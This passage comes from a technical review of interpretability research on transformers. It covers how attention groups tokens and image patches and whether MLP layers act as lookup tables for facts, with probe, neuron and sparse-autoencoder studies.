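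Merging also makes the original tokens harder to identify from the model's vectors. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) trained linear probes to identify the current token and its neighbours from the vector at one position. The probes lost much of their accuracy in the early layers at the last token of multi-token words and names such as "Star Wars", but not at other tokens. The information probably changes form rather than disappearing, since the model could still write out whole words from the vectors that Kaplan and colleagues extracted.

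This trace works poorly as a way to list a model's concepts. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues scored token sequences by how strongly they showed the trace and applied the method to 500 Wikipedia articles. For Llama-2-7b, about 45% of the sequences returned were multi-token words or named entities, but the method found fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama-3-8b, only 5% of the sequences returned were multi-token words or named entities, although others were plausible longer units such as "gold medalists".

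The grouping in these studies differs from the grouping a signature requires. The fragments "po" and "or" are adjacent parts of a word and need not resemble each other or satisfy a common equation. Attention also leaves the result at one position, so the MLP layer receives a single vector, whereas the signature of a circle requires at least five separate points.

### Grouping image patches into objects

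Images provide a closer test. A vision transformer divides an image into a grid of patches and uses them as tokens, so the patches of one object form a set of points, rather like the pixels of a circle. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, asked whether such models represent which patches belong together. They trained a probe on pairs of patch vectors $x$ and $y$:

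$$p(\text{same object})=\sigma\big(x^{\top}W_1^{\top}W_2\,y+b\big)$$

where $\sigma$ converts a score to a probability. The formula has the same form as an attention score. In DINOv2-Large, a model trained on images without labels, the probe was right for 90.2% of pairs. Always answering "different object" would be right for 72.6%. The probe also outperformed methods that first assigned each patch to an object or a class and then compared the assignments.

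Strong object grouping evidently depends on training, not on architecture alone. CLIP, an image model trained to match pictures with captions, reached 82.9%, but MAE, which was trained to fill in masked patches, reached 76.3%, less than four points above the baseline.

A successful probe also does not show that attention uses the information the probe detects. In the middle layers, Li, Salehi and colleagues found correlations of 0.16 and 0.20 between the probe's scores and attention weights, so the scores explain 3–4% of the variance. They attribute the low correlations to attention's many other roles. When they shuffled the part of each vector that the probe reads, a score for separating individual objects fell from 35.1 to 28.2, and the model's training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675. The information therefore seems useful to the model, but the experiment does not show that it helps by directing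 attention.

A later paper, *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026), gives reason to read the 90% figure cautiously. Two random patches of one object are often close together, so a probe can do well by linking neighbours. In DINOv3, the average probability the probe gave that two patches of a large object belonged to the same object fell from 0.74 for close neighbours to 0.50 for the most distant pairs. It fell similarly for objects of other sizes. The probe recognised only 61.6% of same-object pairs on the largest objects, compared with 97.5% on the smallest.

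Singal also found that the probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two objects of different classes. The gap was only about 5 to 6 points for a threshold on cosine similarity, so similar-looking patches do not fully explain the confusion. Li, Salehi and colleagues had already found that later layers increasingly treated three red cars in a test image as one object. These models appear to partly group cars together, as a table of general concepts would, while still keeping them somewhat separate, as object binding requires.

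### Clustering under repeated attention

Mathematicians have studied whether attention groups tokens even without any particular training. In the model of Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, tokens are points on a sphere, and depth is continuous time. Each token moves according to

$$\dot x_i=P_{x_i}\left(\frac{\sum_j e^{\beta\,x_i\cdot x_j}\,x_j}{\sum_j e^{\beta\,x_i\cdot x_j}}\right)$$

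where $P_{x_i}$ keeps the token on the sphere and $\beta$ controls how sharply attention favours similar tokens. Each token moves toward a weighted average of all the tokens, in which similar ones have more weight.

This creates clusters because nearby tokens attract each other more strongly than moderately distant ones when $\beta$ is large. For two tokens 10 degrees apart and $\beta=10$, each gives the other a weight of 0.46. At 60 degrees, the weight is only 0.007, and the tokens approach each other about 14 times more slowly. Tokens therefore quickly form a few clusters, which then merge very slowly. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) reviews a theorem showing that, in three or more dimensions, almost every starting arrangement eventually collapses to a single point.

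The theory describes a heavily simplified transformer. Its query, key and value matrices are all the identity, and it has one attention head and no MLP layers. Every token can also attend to every other token, whereas tokens in language models cannot attend to later ones. Geshkovski and colleagues ran a Wikipedia paragraph through a real model, ALBERT XLarge v2, which reuses the same weights in every layer. The tokens' vectors became increasingly similar with depth, as the theory predicts. But the researchers did not test whether tokens whose vectors became similar shared a concept.

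With other weights, the clusters can depend on much more than similarity. An earlier paper by Geshkovski and colleagues, *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (2023), showed that the value matrix determines what kind of limit the tokens approach. When tokens cannot attend to later ones, the first token attends only to itself and normally settles along the value matrix's leading direction. Researchers had conjectured that, for value matrices with distinct positive eigenvalues, later tokens would almost always end up at the same point as the first token or at the opposite point. *Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart* (Yi, 2026) disproved this conjecture.

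In one of Yi's examples, the value matrix multiplies horizontal components by 8 and vertical ones by 3. The first token is at $(1,0)$ and the second at $(-0.8,\,0.6)$. The query and key weights make the second token give one third of its attention to the first token and the rest to itself. Its attention output is then

$$\tfrac13(8,\,0)+\tfrac23(-6.4,\,1.8)=(-1.6,\,1.2)$$

which points in the same direction as the token, so the token stays where it is. Small disturbances die out, and about 38% of 20,000 random starting arrangements ended in a configuration of this kind. Yi also constructed a stable arrangement of three clusters. Attention can therefore keep groups apart indefinitely, but nothing in the mathematics requires the groups to be concepts.

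Even concept-based clusters would be a poor input for computing signatures, because clustering removes the variation that a signature is supposed to describe. For example, if all the points on a circle merge, their moment matrix becomes that of a single point, which satisfies many equations besides the circle's.

### Heads that copy, and heads that rest

Many heads do things other than group inputs by concept. An induction head, for example, continues repeated text. If "Aunt Sally" appeared earlier and the text has again reached "Aunt", the head attends to the earlier "Sally" and raises the probability that "Sally" comes next. It attends there because a head in an earlier layer has recorded, at the position of "Sally", that the preceding token was "Aunt", which matches the current token.

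Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found a second type of head that copies whole words. They gave four language models a sequence of random tokens followed by a multi-token word, then repeated the sequence and recorded each head's output just before the word was due to recur. They then inserted this output into a prompt without the repetition and measured how much it raised the probability of the word's second token. For example, "waxwing" is split into "w", "ax" and "wing". If a head promotes "ax" before the model has produced "w", it is probably carrying information about more than the next token.

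In Llama-2-7b, the heads that scored highest on this test tended to attend to the end of the earlier word, where detokenisation leaves its result. Disabling them hurt the model's ability to translate and to produce synonyms and antonyms, but not its ability to copy nonsense. Disabling the heads that copy single tokens had the opposite effect. When Feucht, Todd and colleagues disabled 32 of these and asked the model to repeat a sentence, it produced a paraphrase. The results were similar in two other models and less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

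The word-copying heads show that attention can handle concepts as units. But they fetch a concept the model has already assembled from the context, which is closer to lookup than to grouping. They also read from the current text, whereas the table in the analogy contains concepts learned earlier.

One head can also have unrelated jobs. Luger and colleagues describe an early head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that joins pieces of words, for example by attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". The same head links the two tokens of years such as 1776, and attends from one line break to the previous one, which helps the model track line lengths. Naming the head after any one of these jobs would be misleading.

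A different mid-layer head does seem to group inputs by a shared property. It attends to whatever the model has marked as relevant, such as the correct option in a multiple-choice question or a speaker in a dialogue. The features for these cases are nearly at right angles in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. Luger and colleagues tentatively conclude from a handful of examples that the head has a single general function. If they are right, attention can group inputs by a learned property even when their original vectors are dissimilar, which a fixed cosine comparison could not do.

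Other heads often move almost no information. Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head with no useful information to move must still attend to something, often the marker at the start of the text. To correct for this, Feucht, Todd and colleagues multiplied each attention weight by the length of the corresponding value vector and rescaled the results to sum to one. If the start marker has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.05, and another token has a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 1, the corrected shares are 31% and 69%. A large raw weight on the first token is therefore weak evidence that the head is moving information, and even weaker evidence that it has found a group.

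### How feature dictionaries handle attention

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders read one position at a time. A dictionary feature can represent the result of grouping, such as a merged word, but it cannot show which positions formed the group. Researchers connect features at different positions by building attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another and the output on a particular prompt.

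The first such graphs based on cross-layer transcoders treated the model's attention patterns as fixed. With fixed weights $A_{ij}$, the output of a head at position $i$ is

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,x_j$$

where $W_{OV}$ combines the head's value and output matrices. This is linear in the vectors $x_j$, so the influence of each feature is easy to calculate. But the graph then leaves out the reason why $A_{ij}$ is large. For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, it showed a strong connection from the first "Sally" to the predicted "Sally", but did not explain why the model attended to that word. Kamath and colleagues say that for many prompts this omission made the graphs useless.

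Researchers have tried several ways to represent attention more fully. One is to train SAEs on the output of each attention layer. The resulting features describe what the heads together write to a position, but they don't explain why the heads attended where they did.

Another approach is to replace the attention layer with a sparse imitation. A project in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability articles, did this by training multitoken transcoders. An encoder first computes feature activations at each source position. Each feature then moves between positions according to its own attention pattern, a weighted combination of the original heads' patterns. This gives a simpler description of what moves together, but the patterns still come from the original model, so they also need explaining.

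Kamath and colleagues tried both approaches, but errors accumulated across layers, so they instead trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer. This let them calculate how much each head contributed to a connection between features in neighbouring layers. However, influence through the MLP layers is no longer linear as it was with transcoders, and explanations may apply only to the prompt being analysed.

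### Explaining attention scores with pairs of features

To explain the scores themselves, Kamath and colleagues use the fact that a score is linear in each of its two vectors. If an SAE writes the query position's vector as a sum of features $d_m$ with activations $a_m$, and the key position's vector as a sum of features $d_n$ with activations $b_n$, then

$$s=\sum_{m,n}a_m\,b_n\,\big(d_m^{\top}W_{QK}\,d_n\big)+\text{bias and error terms}$$

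Each term shows how much one pair of features contributes. The part in brackets depends only on the weights, so researchers can compute it without running the model on any text, as *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) also explains.

When a text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary", Haiku continues it with "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found that "Mary" features on the query side matched "token after Mary" features on the key side, and that features for the names of aunts and uncles also matched each other. Each pair of features adds the product of its two activations and a weight to the same attention score. With invented numbers, activations of 2 and 3 and a weight of 0.5 add 3 for the first pair, while activations of 2 and 1 and a weight of 0.6 add 1.2 for the second, for a total of 4.2. Because this score combines a match based on word order with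 one based on a shared concept, whether a head groups by concept may have no yes-or-no answer.

In another example from Kamath and colleagues, grouping and matching are hard to separate. When Haiku was asked whether a banana is yellow, "yellow" and "banana" features together raised the attention scores of what they call concordance heads. Other heads responded to mismatches such as "red" and "banana". On the yellow prompt, replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The model thus compared an input with a known property of bananas when computing attention scores, the step that the analogy reserves for grouping.

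*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) uses dictionaries of 24,576 features for GPT-2 small, which gives about 604 million possible pairs of query and key features. One of its methods therefore keeps only the 100 most relevant key features for each output feature, and the 100 best query features for each of those key features. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) uses a few low-dimensional subspaces instead of a large dictionary. It splits a query into one part for the order of items, one for their wording, and a remainder. The size of the remainder shows how much of the score order and wording leave unexplained. If the order and wording subspaces overlap, the split depends on which part one removes first.

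Further training can also simplify the attention itself. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) uses it to make attention sparse. On a prompt about the opposite of "large", five attention components in late layers then carried 80% of the measured influence of the "large" features on the answer "small". All five moved information in parallel from the same earlier token to the same later one. Sparse attention is much easier to inspect, but the retrained model may solve the task differently from the original.

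Feature pairs can also reveal connections not visible in the text. Luger and colleagues found that their country-and-city head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written features about Zambia at that position. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

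Feature pairs explain attention scores more directly than they explain attention weights, because softmax makes each position's weight depend on the scores at the other positions too. A position with a score of 4 gets a weight of 0.98 if the only other position has a score of 0, but 0.02 if the other position has a score of 8. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the feature pairs at every position, but they still have to search by hand for the pairs that kept attention away from the other positions.

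## MLP layers as lookup tables in trained models

In the lookup-table analogy, the MLP layer performs the matching step. Every MLP layer has keys (its neurons' input vectors) and values (their output vectors) by construction, so only experiments can show whether a trained model's keys and values represent concepts.

### What the keys and values contain

In 2019, Sukhbaatar and colleagues pointed out that MLP layers are formally similar to key-value memories. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva, Schuster and colleagues examined what a trained model stores in these layers. They used a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons per layer, and picked ten neurons at random from each layer. For each neuron, they computed the activation on every prefix of every training sentence ("I", "I love" and "I love dogs", for example) and kept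 the 25 prefixes with the highest activations. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25 prefixes and labelled each pattern as shallow, such as a shared last word, or semantic, such as a shared topic.

The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes matched at least one pattern. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, where one neuron fired on text ending in "substitutes". Semantic patterns were more common in layers 10 to 16, where one neuron fired on passages about television shows that had no wording in common. Deleting the last token of a prefix changed the activations more than deleting the first, but less so in the upper layers.

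The keys therefore respond to patterns people can recognise, but this is far from showing that each key represents one concept. Only one student labelled each neuron, a pattern had to appear in only three of 25 prefixes to count, and a neuron's strongest activations may not resemble its weaker ones. The study also lacked a useful comparison with a model with random weights, which Heap and colleagues later made for sparse autoencoders.

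Geva and colleagues read the values by multiplying each output vector by the model's output embedding matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. They then compared the top-scoring token with the one that followed the neuron's strongest prefix. The two almost never matched in the lower layers. From layer 11 the agreement rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess, so even in the upper layers most values do not simply promote the next word. Some neurons do fit the memory description very well. One in layer 15 promoted "part", which was the next word after 92% of its top 50 prefixes, such as "owing in large".

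### Hundreds of entries at once

Geva and colleagues also ran the model on 4,000 new prefixes and found that a typical one activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, or roughly 400 to 2,000 entries. In at least 68% of cases, the top token of the layer's total output was not the top token of any single value in that layer.

For example, suppose one active value gives the tokens A, B and C scores of 3, 2 and 0, and another gives them 0, 2 and 3. The sum is 3, 4 and 3, so the layer favours B, although neither value does on its own. A lookup table returns one of its entries, but this layer returns a sum that may match none of its stored values. This is a serious problem for the idea that the MLP layer finds the one stored concept that matches the input.

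When at least one value's top token did match the layer's, that token was a common word such as "the" or "of" in 60% of cases, and the prefix had fewer than five tokens in 43%. Geva and colleagues suggest that single neurons may cache very common patterns. The layer's output also rarely determined the prediction by itself. The top token in the residual stream usually stayed the same after the MLP layer's output was added. When it changed, the new token was mostly a compromise that had ranked first in neither the stream nor the layer's output.

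### How one model recalls an athlete's sport

Facts about people look like a better case for lookup, since it is hard to infer what people do from their names. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain, neuron by neuron, how Pythia 2.8B completes prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". They used 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%.

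The Google DeepMind team found that the model retrieves a person's sport in three stages. Attention in the first two layers copies the first name to the position of the last name. MLP layers 2 to 6 then turn the combined names into a vector from which a linear classifier can read the sport. Attention heads in much later layers move the sport to the end of the prompt. One head in layer 16 is responsible for most of this transfer, partly because several later heads read its output.

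The team tested this account by removing or replacing the other parts of the model and prompt. Replacing the readout with a linear classifier computed from that head's own weights lowered accuracy from 100% to 98%. Accuracy was still as high as 94% when they deleted the text before the name and replaced the output of every attention layer from layer 2 on with its average. With only the MLP layers up to layer 6, accuracy was 85%, compared with 33% for guessing. The model therefore looks up the sport when it processes the name, whether or not a question about sport came before it.

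This is the closest match so far to the analogy's order of events, because attention first gathers the parts and MLP layers then identify the whole. But the address here is a pair of name tokens, whereas in the analogy it is a geometric property shared by several points, and five layers do the lookup together.

### Recognising names in one step or two

The lookup has to combine both names, because "Michael" and "Jordan" separately do not identify a basketball player. A neuron can do this by computing

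$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{is Michael}+\text{is Jordan}-1)$$

which is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The Google DeepMind team called its simplest hypothesis single-step detokenisation. Each neuron reads the name tokens directly, recognises a set of athletes in this way, and adds everything the model knows about them. A neuron that serves both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan also fires for the unknown Tim Jordan, but if every athlete activates a different set of neurons, the errors should roughly cancel.

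The hypothesis made three predictions, and all of them failed:

- The five MLP layers should work in parallel. In fact, cutting the connections between them clearly damaged performance, especially the connections from layer 2.
- The same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. The team found nine facts that the model knew about Michael Jordan and replaced one neuron's activation at a time with its average. The neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not those that mattered for another. Only his draft year and an Olympic year showed a moderate correlation.
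- Neurons that write to the readout head should themselves combine the two names. For the median athlete, combination at this last step explained only about 23% of the effect, so earlier neurons had already done much of the work. The team warns that this measurement involved many subjective choices.

The alternative was hash and lookup, in which early MLP layers first scramble each full name into a nearly unique vector and later layers map these vectors to sports. (This is ordinary hashing, not the locality-sensitive kind.) Scrambling helps because the incoming vector is a sum, $u_{\text{first}}+v_{\text{last}}$. For any input vector $w$,

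$$w\cdot x_{\text{Michael Jordan}}+w\cdot x_{\text{Tim Duncan}}=w\cdot x_{\text{Michael Duncan}}+w\cdot x_{\text{Tim Jordan}}$$

If both terms on the left exceed a neuron's threshold, at least one term on the right must exceed it. A neuron reading the raw sum therefore cannot fire for the two real players without also firing for at least one invented player. The equation no longer holds after scrambling.

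The MLP layers do break up this sum. On a scale where 0% means that the equation still holds and 100% means that the swapped names look like any other unknown names, their outputs scored 60–70%, compared with 20–40% after the team shuffled the weights. But the early layers produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, whereas pure hashing should treat them alike. A classifier tested on athletes it had not seen in training also reached 50% accuracy in identifying the sport from the raw sum of names, although pure hashing should hide the sport until the lookup begins. Its accuracy improved fairly smoothly through the layers, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. The remaining hypothesis is that the early layers mix hashing and lookup, and the team concedes that such a weak hypothesis is very hard to falsify.

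One neuron in layer 5 looked like a table entry. Its activation separated baseball players from other athletes with a score of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Fixing the activation at its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But the neuron partly amplified information that earlier layers had produced, and on other text it also fired on "External" in "External Links".

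### Why the lookup resisted explanation

Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind stopped after the equivalent of six or seven months of full-time work, without explaining how the neurons store the facts. They suspect there may be little to find. They distinguish generalisation, where learning some examples helps with new ones, from pure memorisation, where it doesn't. If no property shared by many names predicts an athlete's sport, a network has no useful intermediate concepts to compute. A neuron might output 3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge and other arbitrary amounts for other names. One can always describe such a neuron as a table of these amounts, and the network as the sum of its tables.

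This description is exact but gives almost no information, because it fits any function on a finite list of inputs, including a general rule the model has learned. It also makes every MLP a lookup table. The term is informative only when it means that a few identifiable entries produce the answer, and Nanda and colleagues did not find such entries.

The choice of task may have contributed to the failure. Recording the sports of 1,500 athletes takes only about 2,400 bits, while the five layers contain more than 250 million weights, most of which must serve other purposes. A huge number of settings of the weights would give the same 1,500 answers. The task was also not quite pure memorisation, since some surnames hint at a sport.

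### Single neurons for famous names

More recent evidence better supports the idea of individual entries. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched seven models for neurons that respond to one person, place or other entity. They gave the models prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", measured every neuron at the last token of the name, and chose the one whose activation was unusually strong and consistent across prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the chosen neuron was in the first six layers for 99% of 200 popular entities.

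The neuron for Barack Obama was in layer 2. Multiplying its activation by −3 reduced a measure of the model's knowledge about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while the same measure for Trump fell only to 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a similar test. Multiplying by −3 is harsher than switching a neuron off, because it makes the neuron subtract three times what it would normally add.

Yona and colleagues also tried to use a neuron to supply an entity that the prompt did not mention. They replaced the name with "X", gave X the average vector of many entities, and activated the neuron for one of them. They tested this on 109 questions that the model could answer when it saw the name. A correct answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they used the average vector alone or activated another entity's neuron. This is strong evidence that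 one neuron can select a whole set of facts, though Yona and colleagues chose the best of nine activation strengths for each entity, up to 200 times the entity's normal difference from the average.

These neurons behave much as single-step detokenisation predicted, but Pythia's did not. One possible reason is that very famous entities have their own neurons while ordinary athletes share them. The models also differ, and Yona and colleagues found much weaker effects outside the Qwen family. It is uncertain whether the neurons always identify an entity rather than a word. Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron, and versions of "Paris" in several languages likewise led to a single neuron. But the search also returned one neuron for both "Troy" and "Helen of Troy", although that neuron failed the suppression test for Helen.

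### Do models mark concepts as known?

A useful lookup table should signal when a lookup fails. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. For each sparse autoencoder latent and each entity type, they calculated how much more often the latent was active on known entities than on unknown ones, and the reverse. They kept the latents whose lowest score across the four types was highest.

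These latents worked across all four entity types and were clearest in the middle layers, from about layer 9 of the smaller model. The unknown-entity latent fired on "Michael Joordan" and on the invented Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine".

Ferrando and colleagues tested the latents' influence by adding their directions to the residual stream of the chat version of the model. Adding the "unknown" direction made the 2-billion-parameter model decline to answer almost all of 100 questions and claim ignorance about a famous basketball player. With the "known" direction, it refused slightly less often, and in one example generated false details about a player who does not exist. Removing the "unknown" direction from the weights greatly reduced refusals. The added vectors were large, about twice the length of the residual stream vector, but the researchers used random latents at the same strength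 as a control. Effects in larger models were similar but weaker.

The "unknown" direction also reduced how much later attention heads attended to the entity to extract its attributes, and the "known" direction increased it. Something similar seems to happen in Pythia, where the Google DeepMind team found that MLP layer 1 helps determine whether attention extracts a sport but contributes little to which sport it is. Recognising a name and retrieving facts about it appear to be partly separate processes.

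*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a matching circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, the model declines to answer factual questions, and features for known entities suppress that default. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features on a question about Michael Batkin, a name the model did not recognise, it answered that he plays chess. They found the circuit using the method in *Circuit Tracing*, which replaces the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder. The transcoder only approximates those layers, so the interventions on the original model are the stronger evidence.

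The signal indicates that an entity is familiar, but not that the model has retrieved the right entry. A familiar name can suppress the refusal even when the model has stored little else about the person, which may explain some hallucinations. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* describes a case where the model, prompted in Arabic, confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. Steering with entity features still worked on this false association.

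### Does storage have a location?

Before Yona and colleagues looked for neurons that stand for entities, Dai and colleagues searched for "knowledge neurons" that each help to express a particular fact. Niu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis have to do with Knowledge?*, object that the same methods can locate and edit grammatical patterns, such as the agreement between "these" and a plural noun. They conclude that MLP weights store complex token patterns, which do not amount to knowledge. This objection weakens the claim that the entries are concepts more than the claim that MLP layers are lookup tables, since a lookup table can store token patterns. Many of the lower-layer keys that Geva and colleagues examined match such patterns.

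Another objection comes from Hase and colleagues (2023), who found that, contrary to what one would expect, the layers that causal tracing identifies are not the best places to edit a fact. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching in which researchers corrupt the subject of a prompt with noise, restore one internal vector at a time, and note which restorations bring back the right answer. Bau Lab's *Factual Association* explains that changing weights elsewhere can also change the fact.

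The residual stream makes this less surprising, because a later layer can outweigh what an earlier one added. Suppose layer 5 adds 3 to the score of "Paris", and an edit to layer 20 adds 5 to the score of "Rome". The model now answers "Rome", although the entry in layer 5 is intact. The successful edit therefore does not show that the fact was stored in layer 20, or that it was not stored in layer 5. Likewise, a successful edit to layer 5 would not prove that the fact is stored there, so successful edits no longer count as good evidence for the lookup table.

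### Retrieval inside attention

Retrieval might not need an MLP layer at all. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?*, studied a one-layer transformer without one. Each token in their task stands for a list of yes-or-no properties, and the model must name a hidden token from a context of tokens that share most of its properties. In their construction, attention averages the context and the value matrix does the retrieving:

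$$W_V=\sum_t e_t\Big(\sum_{t'\in N(t)}e_{t'}\Big)^{\top}$$

Here $e_t$ is the embedding of token $t$, the embeddings are perpendicular unit vectors, and $N(t)$ is the set of tokens that differ from $t$ in one property. With three properties and a context containing equal numbers of 001, 010 and 100, the token 000 scores 1 because all three are its neighbours. 011, 101 and 110 each have two of the three as neighbours and score 2/3, and every other token scores 0. The model therefore outputs 000, which does not appear in the context. If the context contained only 001 and 010, 000 and 011 would tie with a score of 1.

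The model gathers several clues and then retrieves the one concept that fits them all, as in the analogy, but both steps happen in attention. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the value matrices of trained models with this construction, accuracy did not fall significantly. However, a model without an MLP layer has few other places to store associations, so the result shows that attention can retrieve concepts but doesn't establish that it does so in a full language model. In Pythia, MLP layers and attention both seem to be involved, with the MLP layers producing the sport and a head's value and output matrices translating it into the right word.

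Retrieval from clues is vulnerable to misleading clues. Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-2 correctly put the Eiffel Tower in Paris, but answered "Chicago" if the prompt first stated that the tower is not in Chicago. Small Gemma and LLaMA models made similar mistakes, sometimes only when the prompt repeated the misleading statement several times. Words related to the wrong answer could also shift the prediction, even if the answer itself was not in the prompt, so copying does not fully explain the effect.

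### How many facts an MLP can store

Lu and colleagues write that the capacity of an MLP layer is proportional to its number of neurons. Their design assumes this rather than measuring it, and the assumption doesn't specify how many facts each neuron can hold. At one fact per neuron, the original transformer's MLP layer would store 2,048. An estimate based on information content gives a much higher limit. The layer has about 2.1 million weights, and storing a fact whose answer is one of 50,000 options takes about 15.6 bits. If each weight could store two bits, the layer could hold about 270,000 facts, or about 130 per neuron. Nanda and colleagues guess that a model like GPT-3, with 4.7 million neurons, stores more facts than it has neurons.

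Sharing on this scale is possible because one neuron can contribute to many yes-or-no facts. Thomas Cover's 1965 theorem implies that, for $2d$ vectors of dimension $d$ in general position, a single linear threshold can reproduce half of all possible yes-or-no labellings. With Pythia's 2,560-dimensional vectors, that is 5,120 names. However, sums of name vectors are not in general position. For example, the 10,000 sums formed from a hundred first names and a hundred last names span at most 199 dimensions. Scrambling the sums first, as the early MLP layers partly do, would let each neuron separate many more of them.

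In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) construct an MLP that maps chosen keys to chosen values without training, rather than searching a trained model for facts. An MLP can therefore be a lookup table by design, although training may produce something much messier. Such constructed layers could also help test interpretability methods, since a method for finding stored facts should at least find the ones deliberately built in.

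## MLP neurons compared with learned dictionary features

An MLP layer's output is already a weighted sum of vectors, one per neuron. If these neurons are the model's dictionary, training an SAE or a transcoder on the same layer should add little. Researchers seldom tested this because most assumed neurons were too polysemantic to be useful. Three papers from 2025 and 2026 directly compare neurons with learned features, one using benchmark scores, one using circuit tracing and one using the weights.

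### Benchmark scores

Ye and colleagues treated each neuron as a dictionary entry and scored the neurons on SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. They tested one version that kept every activation and another that kept only the ten largest for each token, which gives neurons some of the sparsity that an SAE gets from training. They compared both versions of the 9,216 neurons in layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B with a public SAE and a public transcoder of about 16,000 entries each.

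| | Auto-interpretability | Detecting known concepts | Absorption (lower is better) | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.782 | 0.846 | 0.087 | 0.699 |
| Transcoder | 0.790 | 0.854 | 0.025 | 0.637 |
| All neurons | 0.710 | 0.827 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Ten strongest neurons | 0.772 | 0.768 | 0.000 | 0.160 |
| Neurons of a random model | 0.679 | 0.798 | 0.007 | 1.000 |

Keeping only the strongest neuron activations almost closes the gap with the SAE in auto-interpretability. The same happened in Llama-3.1-8B, where the SAE scored 0.817, all neurons 0.751 and the ten strongest 0.807. Neurons also show almost no absorption. But the ten strongest neurons, though easier to describe, explain only 16% of the variance in the layer's output. The SAE kept a clear lead on one test, separating correlated attributes such as gender and profession (0.170 compared with 0.041 for all neurons),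 although Ye and colleagues found that test highly unstable.

The full set of neurons reaches 91% of the SAE's auto-interpretability score, but the random model already scores 0.679. Relative to that baseline, the SAE gains 0.103 and the full set of neurons gains 0.031, or 30% as much. The ten strongest neurons gain 0.093, or 90% as much as the SAE. On detecting known concepts, the ten strongest neurons of the trained model score below the random model. That comparison is uneven because the random model keeps all its activations, and a fairer baseline would keep only ten of them.

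How much a random baseline matters depends on the model. Heap and colleagues note that auto-interpretability scores clearly separated trained from random networks in the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues, but not in their own larger models. They suspect that text already has a sparse structure, which random layers largely preserve.

One of Ye's co-authors also rated 50 entries from each method, without knowing which method they came from, by reading the ten texts that activated each entry most. The rater found a clear pattern in 14 of the neurons, 18 of the neurons limited to ten activations, 15 of the SAE latents and 27 of the transcoder features. With samples this small, chance could easily explain every difference except the transcoder's lead, which came mostly from surface patterns such as a particular word or punctuation mark. The counts for higher-level concepts alone were 8,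 9, 9 and 11 respectively. A second rater might have judged some entries differently, but on this evidence most entries in three of the four dictionaries have no obvious meaning.

### Circuits traced through neurons

A circuit is the part of a model responsible for a particular behaviour. If neurons were the wrong units, a circuit made of neurons should need far more parts than one made of SAE latents. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier studies seemed to confirm this partly because they compared SAE latents with the individual numbers in the MLP layer's output vector, which are not neuron activations. No nonlinear function acts on those numbers one at a time, so there is little reason to expect each of them to have a separate meaning. Arora and colleagues instead used the neuron activations inside the layer.

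Their main task was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". They measured this preference, $m$, as the difference between the model's scores for the two verbs. To test a circuit $C$, they fixed every unit outside it at its average activation and computed

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

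where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with all the units at their averages. If the full model scores 5, the averaged model 1 and the circuit 4.6, faithfulness is 0.9. They also ran the reverse test of fixing only the circuit's own units, which should destroy the preference.

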